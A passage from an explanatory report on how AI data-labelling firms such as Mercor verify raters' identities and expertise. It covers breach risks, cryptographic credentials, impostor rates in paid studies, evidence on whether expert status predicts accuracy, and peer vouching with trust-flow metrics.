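On 1 April Lisa Gill filed a class action in a federal court in California, alleging that Mercor's poor security exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft and fraud. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) lists what was reportedly taken: a 211-gigabyte user database, 939 gigabytes of source code, and about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents. It attributes these figures to court filings and the hackers, without saying which figures came from which source. The hackers had a reason to exaggerate, since they were auctioning the data.

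Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going. Meta was apparently more alarmed by the possible loss of its training methods, which competitors could copy, than by the loss of raters' passports, though the passports matter more to the raters.

If the inventory is roughly right, the breach exposed the material that remote identity checks ask for, with each person's document, face, voice and government number together in one place. Companies collect this material to stop impersonation, but an impersonator needs it too. A specialist's interview adds an account of their career in their own words. Someone could register elsewhere in that specialist's name, and the real specialist might later fail a check for duplicate accounts. Victims can't change their faces as they would a stolen password. The stolen scans are less useful against a company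 that reads passport chips.

How long companies keep the records matters a great deal. Outlier's policy allows it to keep verification data for up to two years after a rater's last interaction. Suppose that every platform has a 2 percent chance each year of losing its identity records, and that a rater works for five platforms for a year each. If each platform keeps the records for the year of work and two years afterwards, the rater has a 26 percent chance of exposure:

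$$1 - 0.98^{5 \times 3} \approx 0.26$$

If each platform deleted the records within a month of sign-up, the chance would be under 1 percent. The 2 percent is an assumption, but the comparison holds for any small figure. But a platform that repeats face checks needs something to compare the new picture with, so frequent checks conflict with early deletion unless the rater's device compares them.

### Who gets shut out

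Identity checks also keep out some honest people. With error rates like those in the previous section, about 9 percent of honest applicants would fail at least one step. Others lack documents that the platform accepts. A refugee may have only an expired passport, and a trans applicant may have a degree and a passport in different names. Still others could pass but have good reason not to try. A lawyer in an authoritarian country might be willing to rate answers about its government, but not if an American company stores the ratings with a copy of the lawyer's passport.

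Identity checks can change the data in ways that are easy to miss. Suppose 10 percent of willing raters belong to a group that prefers a certain answer 80 percent of the time, while everyone else prefers it 40 percent of the time. If identity checks remove half of the group and 5 percent of the others, the group's share falls to about 5.5 percent. Overall support for the answer falls only from 44 to 42 percent, but the chance that a panel of five includes anyone from the group falls from 41 to 25 percent. That is a serious loss when the group knows something the others don't, such as whether a phrase is a threat in its dialect.

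A company can give more weight to the members who remain. In this example, each of their votes would count as about 1.8 votes. This works if they think like the people who left, which is doubtful when people left because they feared exposure. A lawyer who will upload a passport has probably had a different experience of the government from one who won't. The company also has to know who belongs to the group, which means collecting more sensitive data.

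### Showing one fact at a time

A platform that wants a pharmacist rarely needs the pharmacist's date of birth. Cryptography lets people prove the relevant facts without revealing the rest. The process starts with a credential that an institution signs digitally, which lets anyone check that the institution issued it and that nobody has altered it since. With an ordinary signed file, though, the pharmacist would have to show the whole file, because removing a line would invalidate the signature.

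Selective disclosure gets around this by having the institution sign scrambled versions of the facts. For each fact, such as "profession: pharmacist", the institution picks a long random number *s* and computes

$$h = H(s, \text{name of the fact}, \text{value})$$

where *H* is a hash function, which turns any input into a short string that nobody can feasibly reverse. The institution signs the list of strings and gives the holder the list, the facts and the random numbers. To prove her profession, the pharmacist sends the platform the signed list together with that one fact and its random number. The platform recomputes *h* and checks that it appears on the list. Her name and birth date remain unreadable. The random numbers are essential, because a century has only about 36,500 possible birth dates and a computer could otherwise try them all in an instant.

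The credential also contains a public key, and the matching secret key stays on the pharmacist's phone. Each time she uses the credential, the platform sends a new random message, and her phone signs it with the secret key. This addresses the problem at Mercor, because a thief who broke into the platform would learn that somebody is a pharmacist but could not impersonate her elsewhere without the secret key.

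The signed list looks the same every time, so two platforms could still discover that they had the same rater by comparing their records. To prevent this, the institution can issue a batch of single-use credentials, or the holder can use a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else. The pharmacist can then prove that she has a valid signature on the fact without showing the signature.

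### One person, one credential

Sometimes a platform only needs to know that each account belongs to a different human being, for example when raters speak for the public. *Personhood Credentials* (Steven Adler and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential for this purpose. The issuer must give each person at most one. Holders must be able to use a separate pseudonym at each service, and neither the services nor the issuer must be able to link those pseudonyms. The proposal relies on AI systems being unable to pass for a person offline or break modern cryptography, as was the case when the paper was written.

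One way to build such pseudonyms gives the holder a secret number *k*, which the issuer certifies without seeing it. The pseudonym at a platform is then

$$N = H(k, \text{name of the platform})$$

and the holder supplies a zero-knowledge proof that an issuer certified the *k* inside it. A second account on the same platform would produce the same *N*, and the platform would refuse it. Another platform has a different name, so it gets an unrelated *N*.

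Someone banned from the platform could no longer come back under a new name. This would also apply to people banned by mistake, so a platform that uses such credentials needs a much better appeals process than the ones raters describe today.

World ID is the best-known credential of this kind in use. A device photographs a person's irises to check that the person has not registered before, and the holder can then prove to websites that they are a unique person. Its collection of iris data has met resistance, and in 2025 a Kenyan court ordered the deletion of biometric data collected in Kenya. Governments and technology companies have built related tools that reveal less than a full identity document. Google added zero-knowledge proofs of age to its digital wallet in 2025, and EU law requires every member state to offer a wallet with selective disclosure by the end of 2026. These wallets don't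 help the many raters who live in countries without them.

### A track record without a name

Proving that a rater is a unique person doesn't show that their work is good. Platforms measure quality by following an account over time. *AVeCQ* (Damle, Chatzopoulos and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that measures quality while still keeping raters anonymous. A rater can prove that their quality score is above a threshold without revealing the score, their name or which earlier tasks they did.

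The score *q* sits inside a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. In a common version,

$$C = qG + rH$$

where *G* and *H* are public points on an elliptic curve and *r* is a random number that hides *q*. If the rater earns two points on a task, the company that posted the task adds 2*G* to *C*, which raises the score inside by two without opening the envelope. The company must also prove that it calculated the change according to its published rules, so it can't quietly mark someone down.

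AVeCQ keeps a public record of every commitment to prevent a rater whose score has just fallen from reusing the old commitment, which holds the higher score. For a new task, the rater disguises their latest commitment with fresh randomness and proves that it matches an entry in the record, without revealing which one. They also submit a hash that combines the commitment with their registration number. Using the same commitment twice would produce the same hash twice, which would expose the reuse. The authority that registers raters knows their numbers and could try to work out who submitted each hash, so the company blends a dummy commitment into the updated one and tells only the rater how to remove it.

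Damle and colleagues tested a prototype on labelling images, averaging reviews and running opinion polls. An image task with two possible answers and 39 raters took less than eight minutes from start to finish, while an earlier anonymous system without quality scores took up to two hours with 11 raters. These tasks have a few fixed answers, so they suit rules that a computer can apply. If a reviewer scores a pharmacist's long written answer, the proof can show that the company did the arithmetic correctly, but not that the reviewer's score was fair.

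Strong anonymity also limits what the company can do about impostors. When it discovers one, it normally removes everything that person submitted, but in AVeCQ it can't tell which earlier answers came from the same rater. It also can't compare raters' habits across tasks. A separate pseudonym for each platform seems a better compromise for specialist work, because it keeps a rater's history together on one platform without connecting it to anything outside. Even then, someone may recognise a specialist from the answers alone if only a handful of people work in the field.

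### Trust and lending

All these systems still depend on somebody to check people's documents or bodies. The issuer of a personhood credential has to make sure that each person registers only once, and AVeCQ relies on its registration authority to do the same. A careless or corrupt issuer could create any number of false people, and the proofs would be valid for all of them. Proofs based on a false licence would also be valid if a licensing body had signed it. Raters have to trust that the issuer protects the data it collects and that the wallet software on their phone does not leak the secret key. These systems do reduce the number of copies of raters' documents, because five platforms need not each hold a passport scan if one issuer has already checked the passport. When the issuer is the state, it already had the information.

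Selective disclosure also depends on platforms cooperating, because a platform can still ask for every field and turn away anyone who refuses. Tax law may require someone to know a rater's real name, but a separate payment company could hold the name and keep it from the people who see the rater's answers.

No cryptographic proof stops an owner from lending a credential. The proof shows only that someone with the secret key approved the request, so a willing owner can keep approving requests while someone else does the work. In AlgorithmWatch's investigation, a broker wanted the details of Bartolome, the fake Spaniard. He would have been just as useful to the broker with a Spanish digital wallet. CoinDesk reported in 2023 that people in China were buying verified World ID credentials.

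A limit of one credential per person still makes the broker's business harder. The project lead who complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts would have needed 40 people to open them, and another person for each replacement account. Cryptographers have also proposed tying all of someone's credentials to a single secret, so that anyone who gives away the key to a rating account also gives away the key to their bank account. That would deter people from giving away the key, but they could still keep the phone and press "approve" for someone else in return for a share of the pay. To catch them, a platform has to check who is at the keyboard during the work, which brings back the selfies and monitoring that led to the complaints against Outlier.

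## Credentials and interviews as evidence of expertise

A company that has verified someone's identity must still check their expertise, such as whether they are a pharmacist. It usually relies on a credential, which is an institution's statement that the person holds a degree, licence or post, and it may also interview them. Credentials come in several forms, and the value of each depends mostly on who supplies it to the company.

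### From the CV to the register

A CV is the weakest evidence because the applicant writes every line. It is still useful because it commits the applicant to dates and employers that the company can check later. The applicant also writes their own LinkedIn page, so it adds little, although ten years of posts and replies from colleagues take more effort to fake. A scanned certificate is hard to check, even though it looks more official, because the applicant supplies the image and a recruiter in San Francisco is unlikely to know what a 2009 pharmacy diploma from Nairobi should look like. Each university designs its own diplomas, without the standard layouts and machine-readable strips that passports have.

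A work email address is better evidence, because an employer had to issue it. The company sends a code to the applicant's hospital address, and the applicant enters it to show that they can currently read mail there. But hospitals also give addresses to accountants, and many universities let graduates keep theirs for life, so the address proves a connection to the institution but not what job the applicant does.

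The best evidence comes directly from the institution. To verify a degree, the company asks the university or a service that holds its records. To verify a licence, it looks up the number in the regulator's register, which normally also shows whether the licence is still valid. A forged diploma does not help an applicant pass either check. To verify a job, the company calls the employer on a phone number it found itself, because the number on the CV may belong to the applicant's friend.

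However, registers cover regulated professions such as medicine, pharmacy and law, and nobody keeps a register of investment bankers or historians. Registers are also national or regional. That may be one reason OpenAI started in the United States when it offered a free tool to "verified" physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists, as described in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*. A platform that recruits in 120 countries would have to check many registers, some of them on paper.

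Even a perfect register only confirms that the person named in it holds a licence. An impostor can copy a real doctor's name and number, often from the register itself, so the company has to match the register entry to the person who passed the identity check.

In *We posted a job. Then came the AI slop*, Losowsky, an editor at the American news site The Markup, describes advertising for an engineer and receiving more than 400 applications within 12 hours. Many could be discredited without calling any institution. Different applicants gave the same phone number, LinkedIn links led to near-empty pages or to other employers, several candidates said they had worked for a firm that seemed to exist only on LinkedIn, and one claimed to have built The Markup's own website.

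Another candidate's CV had some of the same warning signs, but Losowsky knew someone at a company listed on it, who confirmed the job and recommended the man highly. In the video interview, the candidate gave evasive answers and said it was freezing in Morrisville, North Carolina, where he claimed to live, though it was 82°F (28°C) there that day. Losowsky sent the contact a screenshot, and the contact replied that this was not the man they had hired. This showed that the candidate was using someone else's real career history. Companies could routinely send a picture of the applicant when checking references, if the applicant agrees.

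Rating companies reveal little about which of these checks they make. The recruitment company hackajob has advertised for people to review applications to Mercor. When Mercor's software flags a profile as possible fraud, the reviewer compares the claimed education, awards and jobs with what they find online, for instance on LinkedIn. Much of this compares the applicant's claims with other claims the applicant has made. It can catch careless lies, but the software may never flag an applicant who lies consistently. Mercor also makes other checks, such as the background check that the writer Katya had to accept.

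### Interviews with a machine

An interview shows whether an applicant can talk about the work, and gives the company a face and voice to compare with the identity document. At Mercor, an AI system conducts the interviews. Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, reports that these are structured 20-minute video interviews and that Mercor had evaluated 468,000 applicants by February 2025. Human recruiters would need 156,000 hours to interview that many people for 20 minutes each.

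An anonymous applicant's account in Glassdoor's *Finance Expert Interview* (2026) describes a 30 to 45 minute interview with questions about company valuation, working capital and daily routine in an investment bank. The system usually based its next question on the applicant's previous answer. This makes the interview harder to rehearse, because someone who has invented a deal has to keep inventing consistent details about it. It is much less of an obstacle for an applicant using a chatbot that listens to the questions and suggests replies in real time.

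The hackajob advertisement calls detecting such help the "most difficult" part of the reviewer's job. Reviewers watch recordings for paraphrased chatbot text, prompts from off camera, odd timing and suspicious eye movements. Honest applicants can show the same signs. People look away when they think, and someone answering in a third language may pause for a long time and then give a stiff, textbook sentence. Without figures for how often reviewers accuse honest applicants and how often they miss cheats, a pass is hard to interpret.

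A supervised interview at a test centre or university would rule out most hidden help. That is expensive for a rater who will compare fifty pairs of answers, but reasonable for a specialist whose criteria will be used to score many thousands. A cheaper option is to ask about work the applicant can document, such as a published paper, and have someone from the same field listen to the recorded interview.

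### Lying to qualify

Several studies have measured how many people claim a trait they lack when a paid task requires it. Most took place on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small paid online tasks. *Lie for a Dime* (Chandler and Paolacci, 2017) reports four MTurk studies in which a substantial number of workers misrepresented details such as their demographics or the products they owned in order to meet stated requirements. The problem is worst for rare groups, where impostors can account for a large proportion of the responses.

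In 2017 Wessling, Huber and Netzer described similar cases. One of the three had invited MTurk workers who had written more than ten reviews on Yelp, a site for rating restaurants and shops. Almost 900 people began the study, but all but 33 dropped out when asked for a screenshot of their reviews. This shows how much a small demand for evidence can change who takes part. It does not prove that 96 percent were lying, because some of those who left may have been real reviewers who found the request annoying or intrusive. In another case, 17 percent of the respondents in a cancer study had the same worker IDs as respondents in a study about shoulders.

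Lab Manager's *When Research Participation Pays, Some People Lie* reports a randomised experiment in which researchers asked people whether they had recently had a flu shot. In the control group, where nothing depended on the answer, 52.2 percent said yes. Among people told that only those with a recent shot could join a paid study, 63.1 percent said yes when the payment was $5, 62.8 percent at $10 and 62.1 percent at $20. When the study instead required people without a recent shot, between 41.8 and 46.7 percent said yes.

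Random assignment made the groups comparable, so the differences reveal how many people lied even though nobody knows which ones. The people who had a reason to lie in the first case were the 47.8 percent without a shot. The share of them who did so at $5 was

$$\frac{63.1 - 52.2}{100 - 52.2} \approx 22.8\%$$

Overall, the researchers found that 10.5 to 22.8 percent of ineligible people lied. The arithmetic shows that Lab Manager is wrong to describe this range as a share of all participants.

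When a skill is rare, most people who claim it can be impostors even if most people answer honestly, because almost everyone asked lacks the skill. If 2 percent of the people asked were pharmacists and 22.8 percent of the rest claimed to be, more than nine in ten of the supposed pharmacists would be impostors. The subtitle of Chandler and Paolacci's paper describes this situation: *When Most Prescreening Responses Are Honest but Most Study Participants Are Impostors*.

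Higher payments did not increase lying in the flu experiment, but that does not show that a platform can raise its rates to $150 an hour without attracting impostors. In Penn LDI's *Payment, lying and research eligibility*, one of the researchers points out that they tested only three amounts, in a survey. The researchers also found no sign that people who lied about eligibility answered later questions differently. That finding is less reassuring for expert rating, where the answers depend directly on the expertise that an impostor lacks.

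Researchers can reduce such lying by asking about many traits before anyone knows which one pays. A platform that advertises for pharmacists can't hide which trait it is looking for, so it has to ask for evidence. Its applicants also differ from MTurk's workers. Kay (2025) concludes that data from MTurk "simply cannot be trusted", and a broker that interviews people and checks their documents should get more trustworthy data than a marketplace that takes their word. However, the flu experiment used a nationally representative group, so the willingness to lie is not limited to people who do online tasks for a living.

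### What ordinary buyers check

Many people who buy data work never ask for a credential. *The Problems with Proxies* (Rothschild, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 52 people who had posted tasks for AI projects, 38 for research and 14 for commercial products. Most had used MTurk, where workers are almost anonymous. One buyer admitted having "no idea" who was doing the tasks. To find suitable workers, buyers relied on indirect signs, which Rothschild and colleagues call proxies.

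Buyers' proxies for identity concerned English, age and location. Some buyers wanted native speakers and settled for people in English-speaking countries, which excludes fluent speakers elsewhere. One posted tasks during working hours in Britain, Australia and the United States, then tried to guess workers' ethnic background from their writing. To judge ability, buyers looked at how many tasks a worker had completed and what share of them earlier customers had approved. One buyer required at least 50 completed tasks and another required 1,000, while minimum approval rates ranged from 95 to 99 percent. With a 99 percent minimum, a single rejection, even a mistaken or malicious one, would exclude a worker with 50 completed tasks.

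MTurk also sells access to workers with "Master" status, which is unrelated to a master's degree. Amazon awards it for doing thousands of tasks well, but doesn't explain the exact criteria. One buyer calculated that Masters were cheaper overall despite the surcharge, because their results were so much better. Another stopped using them after reading on a forum that ordinary filters would find equally good workers. A track record probably predicts care and reliability on similar tasks, but a record of drawing boxes around cars is poor evidence that someone can judge a drug dose.

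The interviews took place between November 2022 and January 2023, before much of the present demand for specialists, so they are a poor guide to how a company now hires cardiologists. But the buyers rarely took an interest in who the workers were unless the data looked bad. That habit could easily persist, and it would help an impostor whose answers are fluent but wrong.

### Whether a true credential predicts good judgment

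A company that has confirmed every degree and job on its list may be inclined to give the most respected specialists the most influence. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested whether respected experts know more. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 people from fields such as medicine, epidemiology, ecology and the control of animal and plant diseases. The participants ranged from novices with some relevant training to people with decades of experience and over 200 publications.

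Participants first introduced themselves and privately rated everyone's expertise, including their own, from 0 to 10. The researchers used the average rating each person received from the others as a measure of status. Participants then estimated the answers to five to ten factual questions from their field. The researchers knew the correct answers from sources such as unpublished experimental results. For each question, participants gave a lowest and highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence. After seeing one another's estimates, and in most cases discussing them, they answered again.

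People's ratings of themselves correlated with their colleagues' ratings of them at between 0.68 and 0.94, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Status also rose with years of experience in every workshop. In two workshops, most people were strangers and had only introductions of about a minute to go on, but they still rated one another much as they rated themselves. This is a reason for caution about interviews, because a short account of someone's career can create a firm impression of expertise that largely matches the speaker's own.

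Status predicted accuracy much less well. Burgman and colleagues measured how far each best guess was from the truth, so a negative correlation means that more respected people made smaller errors. The six correlations between status and error ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 in the first round and from −0.47 to 0.12 in the second, and none was statistically significant. The researchers concluded that the only way to identify the accurate people is to test them.

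Their figures are consistent with a modest benefit from status. Each workshop had so few people that only a strong correlation could have reached statistical significance. In one workshop with 20 participants, the second-round correlation was −0.441, just short of the magnitude of 0.444 needed for significance. The average correlation across all six workshops, weighted by size, is about −0.18 in both rounds. At that level, status would account for roughly 3 percent of the variation in accuracy, which is too little to justify letting the most distinguished rater make the final decision.

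The study also cannot show that credentials are worthless for keeping out impostors, because the organisers chose only people with relevant training or experience. Burgman and colleagues note that experts usually make better estimates in their field than lay people do, and that experience improves judgment most where feedback is quick and clear, as in weather forecasting. A company can reasonably use a degree to decide who may take part and other evidence to decide whose answers to trust.

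Courts have a similar problem. *Auditing the logical sufficiency of expert evidence* examined the reports and testimony of 11 experts in an Australian case and found information about tested ability for only three of them. One, a bloodstain analyst, had passed written and practical assessments but conceded after a live demonstration in the witness box that some earlier classifications in the case had been wrong.

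### The right field and the right task

A valid licence also covers far more than its holder knows well. A pharmacist who has worked in a high-street shop for twenty years may never have prepared chemotherapy, but the same registration covers both kinds of work. Mercor uses one finance interview for private equity, investment banking and consulting so that applicants need not repeat it for each role, but someone who passes by knowing one field well might then rate answers about another.

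GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry written by specialists, shows most clearly how much a person's field matters. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the results. People who held or were working on a PhD in the relevant field got 65 percent right, or 74 percent excluding questions on which they later recognised their own errors. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34 percent, although they spent over 30 minutes on average and could search the web. Guessing would yield 25 percent. General ability and a search engine were therefore a poor substitute for training in the field, at least on questions chosen to be hard to look up.

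Experts' test scores are much more informative when novices take the test too. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* explains that when experts do no better than novices, either they are not really experts or the test is bad. Testing only experts cannot reveal this problem, because a score of 90 percent means little if novices would also get 90.

Senior experts can be worse than junior ones at detailed checking. *DeepFact* (2026), a project on the accuracy of long AI-written research reports, accepted only current PhD students as raters, partly because they know the recent literature. In trial runs, professors had often paid less attention to fine details, despite their broad expertise. The students checked reports on questions from their own research, so their expertise closely matched the subject.

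Judging an AI's answer is an additional skill. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) asked physicians to answer the medical questions in HealthBench Professional, an OpenAI test of AI systems. The physicians worked in their own specialties, with web access and no time limit. Becker's reports in *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* that they scored 43.7, while OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0. Becker's adds that OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it, which is a conflict of interest.

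A rater may have to judge an answer that is better than the one they would have written. Raters can often do this, but when an AI mentions a drug interaction that the physician rating it has never heard of, the physician has to find out whether the interaction is real or made up. A medical licence is good evidence of medical knowledge, but weaker evidence that the holder will look up the interaction at the end of a long session instead of approving a confidently worded answer.

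Sometimes it is better to change the task so that reviewers need less specialized expertise. *PhysicianBench* (2026) tests AI systems on cases that a board-certified subspecialist had already answered for another doctor. Its 11 reviewers, eight of them in internal medicine, checked that the test material matched the subspecialist's answer, made clinical sense and raised no safety problem. They did not have to settle questions in cardiology or psychiatry themselves, so a general medical background was enough for most of the work.

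### How published projects chose their experts

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI test built from real professional work in 44 occupations, gives the most detailed account of vetting. Its experts needed at least four years of experience in their occupation, and averaged 14. They also needed a CV showing promotion, recognition and management, and had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Fewer than 10 percent of applicants went on to contribute tasks.

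Other projects used quite different evidence:

| Project | Experts | Published evidence of expertise |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Scientists with a PhD or working on one | Scores on the questions, compared with outsiders' |
| DeepFact | PhD students recruited through universities | First-author papers, experience as peer reviewers, hidden quality checks |
| PhysicianBench | 11 clinicians recruited through Stanford networks | Department and years of experience (5 to 12) |
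| HealthBench | 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries | Names and affiliations |
| GDPval | Professionals in 44 occupations | CV, interview, background check, training, quiz |

Recruiting through a university or hospital, as DeepFact and PhysicianBench did, lets a company rely on checks the institution has already made. A Stanford hospital has strong reasons to verify that its doctors are qualified. But this method is hard to expand and produces a group with similar training.

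Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that HealthBench, OpenAI's earlier medical test, involved far more people. Its main safeguard is that outsiders can look up the participants. Becker's *The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI* could list participants with their hospitals because OpenAI's report had named them. A hospital or colleague could then object to a false entry, which is impossible when a paper refers only to "experts". But a list of names does not show who wrote a particular criterion. More work means more contributions that outsiders cannot match to a person, and OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that physicians have now reviewed over 700,000 model responses.

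GDPval's experts are anonymous, but Patwardhan and colleagues name 59 of the experts' former employers, including Goldman Sachs and Kmart. They don't say in their account of recruitment who ran the background checks, what the checks covered, or whether anyone called the employers. In the acknowledgements they thank unnamed "vendor partners", who may have done some of this checking. The project brought in additional experts to grade the finished work, and Patwardhan and colleagues don't say in their description of the grading how the project screened these graders.

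After recruitment, GDPval paid more attention to what people produced. OpenAI's researchers initially read every task themselves and promoted people whose tasks were consistently good to reviewer. The best reviewers became lead reviewers, who could promote others. Each task received an average of five human reviews and at least three. An impostor with an impressive CV would have had to repeatedly produce work that convinced reviewers from the same occupation. This is probably a better safeguard than the interview, although it depends on the first researchers recognising good work in 44 occupations, most of which were not their own.

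Projects that train models tend to disclose less than projects that test them. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) collected what Anthropic has published about its raters. In 2022 the company mainly hired American MTurk workers with Master status, chose the most prolific, and stated that it had not filtered them by agreement "or other direct measures of label quality". For Claude 3, in 2024, Anthropic reported that several data work platforms were responsible for engaging and managing the workers, and it said much the same for Claude 4. Anyone who wants to know how such a project confirmed a rater's medical degree would have to ask the platform. Scale AI's *The human experts behind frontier AI* offers customers "verified experts" in healthcare, law, finance and other fields, but does not explain how Scale verifies them.

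## Vouching by peers

A colleague who has worked beside a pharmacist for ten years knows more about her than a company could learn from a register or a short interview. Vouching uses this knowledge by having one member of a group declare that another is genuine or competent. The declarations form a graph, in which each person is a point and each endorsement is an arrow from the person who vouches to the person they vouch for. A company that already knows a few of these people can follow the arrows to others it has never met. How far it should follow them depends on what an endorsement means and how easily someone can get one dishonestly.

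### Vouching in practice

PGP, an encryption program that Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, relied on a graph of this kind called the web of trust. Each user publishes a key that others use to send them encrypted messages, but an impostor could publish a key under someone else's name. Users therefore sign one another's keys, often after meeting and checking each other's passports. GnuPG, a free program that works the same way, treats a key as valid if it is signed by the user, by one person the user fully trusts, or by three people the user partly trusts. By default, the chain of signatures back to the user can have at most five steps. Each user decides how far to trust other signers, because someone with a valid key may still check passports carelessly.

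The web of trust never spread far beyond enthusiasts. The public servers that stored the keys let anyone add a signature to anyone else's key. In 2019 attackers added so many junk signatures to two well-known developers' keys that GnuPG could no longer handle the keys. GnuPG then stopped importing other people's signatures from those servers by default.

arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before journals have reviewed them, requires new authors to get an endorsement from an established author in the same field. The endorser must have posted a certain number of papers there between three months and five years earlier. They should know the newcomer or look at the paper, but they don't have to check that the results are correct.

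For years, most people with a university email address got this endorsement automatically. On its *latest news* page, arXiv announced a stricter policy on such addresses from 21 January 2026. In mathematics, according to *Math Endorsement*, an author now qualifies automatically only if they have an institutional address and have claimed a paper that a co-author submitted. This change is sensible because the co-author has in effect vouched for the newcomer.

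Endorsement controls who may submit papers, but not how many they submit or how they write them. In September 2026 arXiv received 40,363 submissions, nearly twice as many as two years earlier, and began limiting how often each author may submit, as Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

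Open-source projects, which publish their code and let outsiders propose changes, have a similar problem. Mitchell Hashimoto's *Vouch* (2026) is a tool for managing who may contribute. Hashimoto argues that the effort of understanding and changing a program kept out most unqualified people until AI made it trivial to produce plausible but poor changes. A project that uses Vouch keeps a public text file of people its maintainers have endorsed or denounced. At Ghostty, Hashimoto's own project, newcomers must explain in their own words what they want to change and why. If a maintainer approves, they can submit code. The software automatically closes submissions from everyone else. Projects can also import one another's lists. Hashimoto writes that a later version lets a project keep a second list of people who may vouch for others, much as PGP separates having a valid key from being careful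 about signing other people's keys.

### Real or competent

A company should ask for two separate statements, one about having met the person and one about having worked with them. The second should name the field and the years. A neighbour can confirm that a pharmacist is a real person with a certain name and face without knowing whether she can calculate a chemotherapy dose. The editor of a medical journal may know from years of email that her reviews are excellent, but not what she looks like.

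Vouching through a chain of people also works better for identity than for competence. If everyone in the chain checks identities carefully, the last person is probably real. Competence is harder to establish this way because each person may be vouching for a different kind. A pharmacist might vouch for an oncologist, who vouches for a statistician. Both endorsements could be correct, and the company would still have a statistician rating drug doses. Even within one field, peers' esteem predicted accuracy poorly in the workshops that Burgman and colleagues ran, so endorsements are better suited to keeping impostors out than to ranking specialists.

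### Referrals for a bonus

The brokers that supply raters already pay people to recommend others. Mercor gives a referrer 20 percent of the new rater's earnings, up to four times the rater's hourly rate. The referrer reaches that limit after the rater has worked 20 hours and has no financial interest in what happens afterwards. Mercor's *Know great people?* gives the average pay as $106 an hour, so a referral at that rate would bring at most $424. The page also advertises up to $15,000, but an hourly contract would have to pay $3,750 an hour to produce that much, so the largest bonuses presumably come from other kinds of contract. micro1 pays a fixed bonus of up to $3,000 after 10 approved hours, according to *Refer your network to help build the future of AI*.

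Neither company requires referrers to be raters or to have expertise in the candidate's field. micro1 sets no limit on referrals. Mercor advises people to refer candidates they can "personally vouch for", but it allows each referrer's link to bring in up to 100 people every 30 days and each referrer to have up to 5,000 active referrals. An earlier Mercor policy allowed 100 a day. Mercor also lets referrers buy job advertisements on LinkedIn to find candidates, provided they don't use its name.

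Some of Mercor's rules do address abuse. It bans people who refer themselves through a second account, and its *Expert Referral Program Terms and Conditions* allow it to withhold payment for misleading referrals. If a candidate disputes a referral, the referrer must produce messages in which the candidate acknowledged it. Such messages prove the two were in contact, but a referrer could have exchanged them with a stranger.

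Referred candidates still have to pass the usual evaluation. Mercor advertises that they are ten times more likely to be hired. This may be because referrers choose good candidates or because recruiters favour referred ones, and we can't tell which from the figure. If recruiters are more lenient with referred candidates, the referral bonus gives impostors a way to get easier treatment.

Employee referrals show how vouching can fail. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The new $30,000 side hustle* (2025) describes a technology worker who referred over a thousand people to his employer in 18 months, nearly all of them strangers, and earned about $30,000. Just over half a dozen were hired, or under 1 percent. The hiring platform Greenhouse puts the usual rate at 1 in 25 for referred candidates and 1 in 200 for other outsiders. His referrals therefore did about as well as cold applications, as one would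 expect if he knew nothing about the candidates.

Quotas can have the same effect as bonuses, because a recruiter who has to bring in 100 new people a week can't know their abilities. A data worker called Ephantus told Arends and Cleary that at companies he had worked with earlier, more than 100 trainers in Kenya each had to bring that many people to boot camps every week.

A better bonus would depend on the quality of the new rater's work over a longer period. Bond, Labuzova and Fernandez note in *At the Expense of Quality* (2018) that employers often pay the bonus only if the new employee stays for a set time. For raters, accuracy on work the company has checked would be a better condition than time, since an impostor can easily last 20 hours.

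### Following trust through the graph

Simply counting endorsements doesn't work, because someone with ten fake accounts can give each of them nine endorsements. *Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification* (Levien and Aiken, 1998) works out the best protection that any calculation based on endorsements could offer, and presents one that achieves it by treating trust as a flow through a network. *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics* (Levien, 2004) describes how a related method worked on Advogato, a website for free-software developers. According to C2 Wiki's *Advogato Trust Metric*, members certified one another as Apprentice, Journeyer or Master, and all trust started from four fixed members.

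Suppose a company knows one pharmacist, Ana, and wants to decide which of seven other accounts to accept. It gives each account a capacity, which is the most trust that can enter it. Capacity falls with distance from Ana, from 6 for Ana herself to 3 at one step, 2 at two steps and 1 beyond that. Each accepted account keeps one unit of trust and can pass the rest to accounts it vouches for. A computer finds the flow that lets as many accounts as possible keep a unit. Emma, who is honest, has mistakenly vouched for Xavier, a fake account that vouches for two more fakes.

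| Account | Endorsed by | Capacity | Receives | Keeps | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | The company | 6 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Ben | Ana | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chloe | Ana | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Dev | Ben | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Emma | Chloe | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Xavier (fake) | Emma | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Yann (fake) | Xavier | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zoe (fake) | Xavier | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The company accepts all five honest people and one fake. Xavier could create another thousand accounts and none would get in, because he has no trust to pass on. Emma could also endorse all of them herself, but she has only one unit to give. In general, if *C* is the set of honest members who have endorsed a fake, and *c*ₓ is the capacity of member *x*, then

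$$\text{fakes accepted} \le \sum_{x \in C} (c_x - 1)$$

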